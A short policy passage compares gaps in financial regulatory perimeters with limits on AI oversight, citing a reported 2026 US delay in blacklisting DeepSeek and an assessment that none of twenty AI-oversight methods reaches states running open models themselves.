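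In finance, one regulator can easily have the information about a risk while another has the power to act on it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, the economist Gustavo Pessoa argues that regulators should be able to see similar risks whatever the legal form of the firm that takes them. He says that monitoring those risks requires legal authority and institutional ability as well as data. A securities regulator may notice withdrawals from a fund before the bank supervisor notices trouble with loans. Rauterberg and Zhang (2025), in *Shadow Banking and Securities Law*, find that American bank regulators lack clear legal authority over shadow banks, while the SEC already has wide authority over most of them. Perfect repo data at the Federal Reserve in 2006 would therefore have been of limited use unless the SEC had been willing to act on it.

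In AI, officials sometimes have the power to act but hold back for other reasons. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a panel of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration delayed to avoid friction with Beijing. An earlier warning would not have removed that concern.

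Some users are beyond the reach of all these instruments. Ansari rated twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use, and found that large commercial providers already have working technology for fifteen of them, but that none is adequate against a capable state that runs a model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. The conclusion about states is hard to dispute in any case, because a government that runs a downloaded open model on its own chips isn't renting them from a company that could check its identity, sends no requests to an American company, and won't fill in a register.
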